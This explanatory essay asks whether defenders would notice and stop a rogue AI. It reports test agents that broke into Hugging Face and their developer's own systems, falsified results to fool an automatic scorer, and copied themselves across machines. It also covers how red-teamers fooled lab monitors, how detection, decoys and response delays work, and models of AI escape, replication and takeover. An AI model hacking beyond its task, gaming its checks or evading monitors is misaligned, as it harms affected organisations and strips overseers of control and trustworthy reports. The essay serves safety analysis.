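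OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. The staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI then realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

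So Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut it off in a little over two days, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that the attackers were its own. Sources disagree about the contacts in between. Willison, working from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the customer inquiry to July 16. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported for Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters article without naming them, but its later report agrees with the article's main point, that OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face had contained the threat. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, so most details of what happened inside the company come from OpenAI.

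Even two days was slow compared with the agents, which went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In the example of the million agents, ten investigators needed about 25 hours on average to reach the real alarm. The Hugging Face attack also took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious signal alerts a responder within minutes on any day.

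Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it couldn't determine, so the attack was already shrinking before the company cut it off.

### Alerts that nobody understood

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the Internet when it shouldn't have, and exchanging messages with other agents. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and correctly worked out that the agents were using a software server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

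The agents kept going until they overloaded the server, which failed on July 4. The next day, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to reach the Internet. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the Internet. The incident managers had not grasped how much the communication between agents mattered.

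In these cases the monitoring produced an alert that led people to investigate, but they treated what they found as a fault in a test rather than as a sign of what the agents might do next. This differs from the base-rate problem, because the responders on June 27 had a real alarm and had traced it to the right test, but misjudged how serious it was.

Hugging Face had a similar difficulty on a shorter timescale. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes the company's later, more detailed account of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to that summary, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company failed to connect them and raise the level of alarm as it should have. This seems to conflict with the company's first statement, which said it caught the attack by connecting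 signals. Both can be true if the company connected the signals late. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organization SANS, describes the agents' early exploration as a series of signals, each too weak for anyone to have passed on.

### Whether monitoring was switched on

OpenAI was monitoring its networks and accounts throughout, and all the alerts came from that monitoring. It was not running the system it now uses to monitor agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI had mostly used such monitoring on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research tests. The test agents also lacked the filters and instructions that come with its commercial products, as well as an "auto-review" feature in which another model checks risky actions before they happen.

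OpenAI wrote that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the auto-review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. If both claims are right, the agents were fairly easy to detect with tools the company already had or could soon build. But OpenAI made both judgments after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. It also hasn't shown how many harmless runs the same monitors would flag, and without that number nobody can tell whether false alarms would far outnumber real ones, which is the base-rate problem.

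More worryingly, an unnamed source told Satter and colleagues at Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of the models. The reporters couldn't establish any link to the July attack, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

An alert also has to reach somebody who can stop the agents. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. That is quick by the standards of ordinary office work, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

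OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a chain-of-thought monitor flags something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, which would have helped on June 27 if somebody had classed the alert as serious.

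Decoys are another way to get better alarms. SANS recommends scattering fake credentials and fake systems around a network, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. An honest agent has little reason to touch a decoy, so false alarms should be rare. Suppose a decoy catches only half of all rogues but attracts one ordinary agent in a million. With one rogue among a million agents, about a third of alarms would be real, compared with one in a thousand for the monitor that catches 99%. OpenAI is also adding such tripwires. They would be less useful against a rogue that does nothing outside its job until it is ready to attack.

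### Other cases from 2026

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30. Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April.

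| What happened | When | When somebody noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software server | June 26 | Alert on June 27, takeover found on July 5 | By early August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 13, OpenAI on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
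| OpenAI's agents break into more of its research systems | July 19 | July 19 | By early August |

The public learned of the Anthropic breaches up to about three months after they happened, and of some of the government cases after a similar delay. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June, and the Associated Press reported only in late September on OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer. A company may know about an incident for some time before announcing it, so these gaps are upper limits on how long discovery took. Delayed disclosure still hurts the defense, because other companies can't look for a pattern of behavior they haven't been told about.

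The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, malicious code reached a human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a software project, and the maintainer rejected it. This is encouraging because the maintainer could stop the harm through ordinary review, without knowing that an AI wrote the code or why. For the same reason, though, a rejection may not warn anyone else that there is an AI to look for.

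### Careless agents and careful ones

These incidents give a good deal of support to the view that defenders would notice a rogue. Hugging Face caught hundreds of capable agents within days, with help from an AI system. Commercial models had refused to help, but once the company found an AI that would, the company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The agents scanned networks, overloaded a server and wrote openly about their deceptions in their chains of thought. The better monitoring that OpenAI describes depended on money and priorities rather than on solving a scientific problem.

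But these agents hardly tried to hide from people. They tried to mislead the automatic scorer, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and said that none of the tampering it observed had changed the records its monitors ultimately see. The agents were trying to pass a test that would soon end, so they had no reason to stay hidden for months. If it takes days to recognize agents like these, a system that had been planning for years and understood what its monitors looked for could presumably hide much better.

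For a blitz, I think the record is moderately reassuring about noticing and much less so about speed.

Somebody will probably notice a mass attack within days because it produces so many signs, but the agents in July needed only hours to spread from one machine to many. The same record is poor evidence about a slow takeover attempt because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed, and would omit an AI that had spent 2026 quietly doing its job while preparing for a later attempt.

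## Could a head start decide the contest before defenders respond?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread in hours, and people needed days to cut them off. Whether a delay like that could make the defenders lose the whole contest depends on what the attacker can do in that time.

An AI that moves first may benefit from surprise, a lead in capability, or compounding growth. Surprise ends when the defenders respond. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941 but lost the war, partly because America could still build many more ships and aircraft. A lead in capability, which lets the rogue do things no other AI can do yet, ends when another AI catches up. Compounding growth has no built-in end, because the rogue uses each gain to make the next. It can turn a small head start into a large one, as with the rogue that began with 1% of the world's resources and drew level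 in nine months.

Surprise alone would let the rogue win only if it used the first hours or days to do something the defenders could never undo. Most arguments that the defenders would lose quickly therefore rely on the rogue's lead in capability, its growth, or both.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered the most extreme kind of lead, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. This means technology and other strengths great enough for their holder to dominate the world completely, though the holder might never use them, or might try and fail. Bostrom thought the chance of one project gaining such a lead depended a lot on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had started. If it took decades, several projects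 would probably be under way at once, making it harder for any of them to get far ahead.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is gradual. He put the chance at 30% or more, accepting for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Other people who expect gradual progress, by contrast, often conclude that no single AI will ever have such an advantage.

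His argument began with military history. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 years to just under four months should be worth as much as 30 years used to be.

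Kokotajlo thought a company could get that far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead of each of the others, even though together they discover much more. The leading project only has to keep its secrets for a few years. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since people would still do most of the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make an atomic bomb.

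Everybody else could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replied to this objection that sharing AI research is harder than organizing a trade embargo, because so much of the research depends on a few unusual people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a decisive advantage. This second point doesn't weaken the defenders' case, since they would want a coalition that strong.

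He also guessed that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. A reader objected that the German army would soon have collapsed in 1910, because nobody then could have supplied the goods it relied on. A rogue AI would have a similar weakness as long as people made its chips and electricity.

### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious error by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

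Suppose the second-best laboratory is 100 ideas behind the best one and gains 100 ideas a year, so it is one year behind. If published research then speeds up tenfold, the second laboratory gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 100 ideas lasts only about five weeks. But if each laboratory speeds up because of its own secret discoveries, the second goes through the same acceleration a year after the first. It stays a year behind, and a year now brings as much progress as ten did before.

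So a lead becomes more dangerous when progress comes mainly from secrets, and shrinks when it comes mainly from research everyone can use. Kokotajlo wrote that the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" from his original argument, at least for a world where many groups share the work. He compared keeping a three-year lead in such a world to stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

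Kokotajlo did not give up the idea altogether. He thought a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answered that he was picturing a company that, once its own AIs had taken it over, took over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than war.

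Given this correction, his more recent view that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose depends heavily on secrecy. Six months is a much bigger lead if the leader has kept its research secret than if its rivals have been reading the same papers.

### What one system would need to pull away

To leave everyone else behind, an AI would have to improve itself quickly, have enough computers to do so, and keep the work secret.

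The best recent estimate of how quickly AI could improve itself comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They studied a loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI from the same computers. They asked when this loop would keep speeding up without any additional people or computers from outside, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when

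(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The first term is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on the economists' capability scale. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

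This means that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

Nobody has measured the real figure well. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (4 to the power of 1/16 is 1.09). To average 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate survey reported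 gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point by the same arithmetic.

An average can hide a recent jump, though. If a doubling of productivity had come from the last four points alone, each point would have raised productivity by about 19%, well above the threshold. The economists think the figure is rising. In a July 2026 research note, two of them, both at the evaluation organization METR, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

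Even if the loop passed the threshold, it could stop because researchers ran short of data or of computers for experiments, or because AI was good at only some parts of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) makes the broader point that knowing there is a feedback loop isn't enough to predict how fast growth will be. An AI may get better at most tasks without getting better at the ones holding research back. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in areas where a computer can easily check the results, such as software and mathematics. A rogue AI with a lead in those areas might be an extraordinary hacker but no better than anyone else at running a factory.

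The threshold matters especially for a rogue that is cut off from new resources. A company whose AI is below the threshold can keep improving it by adding researchers and computers. An isolated rogue can't add either, so unless the loop is self-sustaining, the rogue's progress will slow while its rivals continue to grow.

Some algorithms also help only at a large scale. The economists illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If real algorithms are even partly like this, an AI hiding on a few machines can't make up for a shortage of computers just by inventing better algorithms.

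Most of the computers a rogue AI needs are in AI laboratories, where staff can watch the machines but also expect AI to use a great many of them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A rogue AI's secret experiments might be hard to pick out from that much legitimate work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and who disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, but would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that it would be very difficult for current models to do the same, because they rely on readable chains of thought for hard tasks.

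### How large the leads are now

Public rankings suggest that nobody stays ahead for long. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, found that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. It also found that open models trail the best models by about four months.

Kokotajlo considered 0.3 years the shortest lead worth having in a world where progress was 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Seven weeks is less than half of that, and the four-month gap for open models is slightly longer than it. If these figures described the whole situation, a rogue AI would nearly always face others about as capable as itself, and Kokotajlo's hope for several companies within three months of the leader would look realistic.

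But Epoch can rank only the models it can test, and a laboratory may use a stronger one internally for some time before releasing it. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noticed that OpenAI's daily spending on AI for its median researcher rose from about $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, they had it for about five weeks before the first customers got it in early September. That is nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of the public ranking, so the strongest model at any moment may not be in the ranking.

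Frequent changes at the top also don't show how large the gaps are. A company can hold first place for seven weeks with a narrow lead or a wide one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if acceleration became self-sustaining, even small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in what their AIs can do. Past turnover would then be a poor guide, because it happened while the feedback loop was weaker.

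A lead also helps whichever side has it. If the most capable AI is aligned, the defenders have the head start, and a rogue from the second-best laboratory has to catch up. The defenders can lose that lead if they pause their own models while the rogue keeps going.

### How fast an escaped AI could grow

An AI that leaves its laboratory escapes the people who could switch it off but loses the laboratory's computers. In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and avoid shutdown on their own. Researchers have since tested many of the abilities this would require.

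*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covers four of the steps an AI would need to take to spread copies of itself: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, getting the copy to run on another computer, and staying there for a long time. The five models in its first tests could rent computers and steal weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many businesses require of new customers, and to set up copies that would keep running.

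The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses these tasks to track progress. Models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate, but passing is weaker evidence that it can, because a model that completes every step separately may still be unable to combine them.

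In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent to break into another computer, copy a complete model onto it and start the copy running. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
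| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed a smaller open model instead of copying themselves, because they run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights. Some open models copied themselves, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread through a chain of three further machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

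If every copy kept making another at that pace, there would be more than 100 million within a day, but the AI would run out of vulnerable machines powerful enough to run it long before reaching that number. Every target in the study had suitable hardware, one easy security hole and no defenses. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization Palisade Research did the study, as saying that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. It also quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

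Their disagreement is over the chance *s* that an attempt to copy succeeds and the average number *m* of attempts a copy makes before defenders remove it. Each copy produces *m* × *s* new ones on average, and the population grows only if that is more than one, as with an epidemic. At the 33% success rate in the study, a copy would need to make just over three attempts. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded on real networks, it would need more than a thousand, and each would be another chance for somebody to notice. Defenders can reduce *s* by fixing security holes and *m* by finding copies sooner, and cutting both tenfold would reduce the number of new copies each one produces a hundredfold.

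An escaped AI could rent computers instead of stealing them. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that AIs could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent servers and property for them. Since the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities might struggle to recognize what was going on. Using a human renter would also get around the identity checks that stopped the models in *RepliBench*.

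Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. An AI that secretly controlled its developer's data centers would start with that many copies, while one that had escaped to a rented server might start with only one. A rogue AI hidden inside a laboratory therefore looks considerably more dangerous than one that has escaped, at least at first.

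METR studied this more dangerous case in early 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents there could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. These findings predate both GPT-6 Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face, so the reassurance they offer is already somewhat dated.

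### The Washington exercise

The most discouraging story about a head start comes from a game in Washington, D.C., in which a group that included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials played through a scenario based on *AI 2027*. According to one participant, the rogue AI revealed itself about as clearly as anyone could hope. The players responded by shutting down AI worldwide and unplugging the servers.

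The shutdown took a few months to complete, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the discussion at the end, most players agreed that they had lost. They thought the AI would probably outmaneuver everyone else and expand its power, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people, or using a method they hadn't thought of.

The players predicted that the AI would win, based on how clever they imagined it to be, but the game stopped just as the limits on an escaped AI would have begun to matter. With the world's AI servers unplugged, a rogue AI on a few computers would have very little hardware for running copies or improving itself, and few powerful machines to break into. It would have to rebuild while governments everywhere were looking for it. A superintelligent AI might still manage that, but the exercise can't show how likely that is.

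The players had also switched off their aligned AIs, so the exercise doesn't test whether those AIs could have stopped the rogue one. The participant who described the exercise thought this was one reason the players lost. Karnofsky's essay makes the related point that where people run few AIs, a single rogue AI can copy itself with little competition for servers.

The game does illustrate the danger of a slow response. If the players had finished the shutdown in days, the AI might never have reached those last few computers. They might also have done better with a narrower shutdown that stopped the rogue model and its close relatives but left other AIs running to search for the surviving copies. They would have needed to know which AIs they could trust to do this.

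## Is attack easier than defense in computer networks?

A rogue AI that is down to a few hidden computers, as in the Washington exercise, will try to get more, and the quickest way is to break into other people's. Aligned AIs would try to keep it out. The defenders have far more money to spend than the rogue, so the outcome depends heavily on how much a dollar of defense achieves compared with a dollar of attack.

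### Spending on attack and defense

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a military example in which a country has to invest $3 million to defeat an opponent that has invested $1 million in defense. The balance is then 3:1, meaning each dollar of defense offsets three dollars of attack.

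Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in computer networks. Suppose defenders must spend three dollars to offset each dollar spent on attack. If a rogue AI had 1% of the world's resources and spent it all on hacking, the defenders could still hold it off by spending 3% of the world's resources on security. They would run out of resources only if each dollar of attack took more than 99 dollars of defense to offset. But if they spent only 1% of their resources on security, as in the earlier example, the two sides' spending would be about equal, and even a slight advantage for attack would favor the rogue.

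Nobody knows the true ratio between offense and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions published estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, also doubts that a single ratio exists, because the answer depends on whether one counts money, physical damage or the power to coerce.

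The ratio can also change when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion, which is Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding. Their example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Half a wall is worth much less than half as much as a whole one because an attacker can go around it. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have done better.

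Garfinkel and Dafoe built a similar model for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

flaws it can use. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

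| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides invest more in finding flaws, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender. When each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender fixes them faster than the attacker finds new ones.

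AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws, so both will search more. Better AI could make networks less safe for a while and then much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect ambiguous, because attackers and defenders who use automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do. Defenders would then more often have fixed a flaw by the time an attacker finds it.

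The model gives some support to the idea that a large majority can protect itself. If the defenders always find *R* times as many flaws as the rogue, the number it can use never exceeds *N* ÷ 4*R*, where *N* is the total number of flaws. With 100 flaws, that limit is 25 if both sides find the same number, but about 0.25 if the defenders find 99 times as many. With a million flaws, even a 99-fold advantage could leave the rogue with about 2,500.

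The number of flaws matters as much as the ratio, and AI may add flaws by writing a lot of new software. If the number of flaws doubles along with the number each side finds, the attacker has twice as many to use. The basic model leaves out both new flaws and the time users take to install a fix.

### One hole or thirty-two steps

Two short calculations give opposite impressions of how hard it is to defend a network.

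Suppose the defenders run 10,000 systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of being secure. On average, ten of them will have a hole, and the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. An attacker that can try them all is almost certain to get in somewhere.

Suppose that an intrusion needs 32 steps, and that each step has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The defenders only have to notice one step to detect the intrusion, so the chance that it stays hidden is 0.9³², or about 3%.

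The calculation with 10,000 systems fits an ordinary break-in, where the attacker doesn't care which ten systems are open. A criminal seeking a ransom can target any company that will pay, and a rogue AI that needs somewhere to run a copy of itself can use any computer with the right hardware.

It would matter a lot in a takeover. Ten systems are only 0.1% of the total, and they probably don't control weapons, power grids or the data centers of AI companies. To reach systems that do, the rogue would have to attack particular targets, which are probably better defended than average. It would also have to move from one machine to the next and keep its access while people and other AIs looked for it, so the calculation with 32 steps is closer to this case.

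The 3% figure is very sensitive to how careful the attacker is and how many steps it needs.

| Chance that each step escapes notice | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |

An AI that defenders notice at one step in a hundred, rather than one in ten, has a good chance of staying hidden throughout. A rogue AI could also try more than once. If each attempt had a 3% chance of succeeding unnoticed, it would have about an even chance of at least one such success in 20 attempts. But its chance of succeeding before anybody notices anything would still be only 3%. Defenders would notice most of the other attempts, and could use what they learned to find the rogue or close the holes it was using.

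Defenders also have to respond when they notice a step in an attack, and Hugging Face was slow to connect the signals it had. Even so, the agents lost their access within days. The break-in succeeded, but such brief access is a poor basis for holding power over anyone.

The 32-step calculation applies less well to a blitz than to a slow takeover, because the rogue doesn't need to stay hidden once it attacks. It only needs to do irreversible damage before the defenders remove it. Any preparations still have to go unnoticed.

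Both calculations also assume that each event is independent, but real systems share a lot of software. Lohn cites Log4j and Heartbleed, flaws that affected a large part of the Internet because so many programs used the same components. Suppose all 10,000 systems run identical software with a 0.1% chance of containing a hole. The chance that none has a hole rises from almost zero to 99.9%, but if there is a hole, all 10,000 systems are open. The average number of open systems is ten in both cases. A criminal would prefer the independent case, where around ten systems are almost always open, while a rogue AI attempting a takeover would prefer the small chance of getting into everything at once.

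AI could make this problem worse if a few models write most of the world's code and repeat the same mistakes. But Lohn points out that people could tell those models to vary their designs, which is hard to arrange among human programmers.

### How AI changes the contest

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might affect each one. The two calculations correspond to the arguments that attackers have the advantage because they need only one success, and that defenders have it because attackers must get through all of a target's defenses.

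Several of the best arguments for defense rely on the defenders owning the network. They decide which machines connect to each other, what software runs on them and who may use it, and they can record almost anything that happens there. Most organizations use this control badly today because they can't afford enough experts. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, every organization could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do now. Small organizations might even become harder to attack than large ones, since they have less to protect.

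Owning the network also lets defenders run more powerful AI. They can put a large model next to their data and have it examine everything. An intruder's AI has to either run on the defenders' computers, where staff may notice the extra load, or exchange data with a model elsewhere, which creates traffic they may also notice. A rogue AI may therefore have to use a smaller, less capable model inside the network, which is a serious handicap if it depends on being smarter than the defenders. It can still do some work undetected on its own machines, such as looking for flaws in open-source software.

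Defenders also outnumber attackers and can share what they learn. When one company discovers a new kind of attack, security firms can quickly warn their other customers, so an attack that works on the first target may fail on the thousandth. This is the closest thing in Lohn's list to the claim that many good AIs would defeat a bad one. But sharing helps less with a hardware flaw, which may be hard to fix even when everybody knows about it.

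Attackers have the advantage of choosing whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, while defenders have to protect against theft, sabotage and every other kind of attack at once. AI could increase this advantage by letting attackers react to brief opportunities, such as the days after a new security flaw becomes public. But Lohn thinks defenders may gain more from speed in such cases, because attackers are already fast and defenders have more room to improve.

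He is less sure that superior intelligence would protect the defenders. Suppose a defending AI finds and blocks a million ways into a system, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker gets in if even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If each has a 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, the defender blocks all thousand only 37% of the time. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in.

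The overlap matters even more if the rogue is the stronger AI, as Kokotajlo fears. It would find holes that the defenders' AI can't, and searching harder with the weaker AI might not help.

Some defenses would hold even then. Engineers can prove mathematically that certain programs are secure, provided that assumptions such as reliable hardware are true. Even a very intelligent attacker could break such a program only by attacking those assumptions, which leaves defenders much less to protect. Most encryption in use today has no such proof, and experts only believe that it is hard to break. Lohn suggests that advanced AI might help people design provably secure replacements. If defenders can use provably secure programs widely before a rogue AI gets far ahead, its lead will help it less.

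The defenders' AIs also give an attacker a new target. People can trick AI models into overlooking real things or detecting things that don't exist, and Lohn notes that more capable models have historically been easier to manipulate. A rogue might persuade a defensive AI to wipe healthy machines or disconnect an important service. Defenders can limit this risk by restricting what their AIs may do on their own, but then they lose some of the speed that makes those AIs useful.

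Lohn's other arguments apply differently to a rogue AI than to the human attackers he mostly had in mind. Criminals hold back because they fear arrest, and governments because they fear retaliation. Neither fear would restrain a rogue AI much, although it would have reason to avoid anything that might get it shut down.

Lohn concluded that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, with no single answer overall. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, are more inclined to think attackers have the advantage. They argue that exploiting a weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything, but they offer no measurements. A large population of aligned AIs might make coordination easier, if people allow those AIs to share information and act on it.

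### How far AI attackers get

The UK AI Security Institute built the best-known recent test of AI attackers, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to go from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute limited how much text the models could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

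With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Even 11% would be remarkable, because two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

The network had no active defenders and lacked the defensive software that companies often use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

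The test measures whether an AI can carry out 32 steps, but not whether it can do so unnoticed. If the model has a 30% chance of completing them and an independent 3% chance of staying hidden, its chance of doing both is about 1%. The two chances probably aren't independent in practice, because an AI trying to avoid notice might have to work more slowly or give up the easiest route, which would make it less likely to finish.

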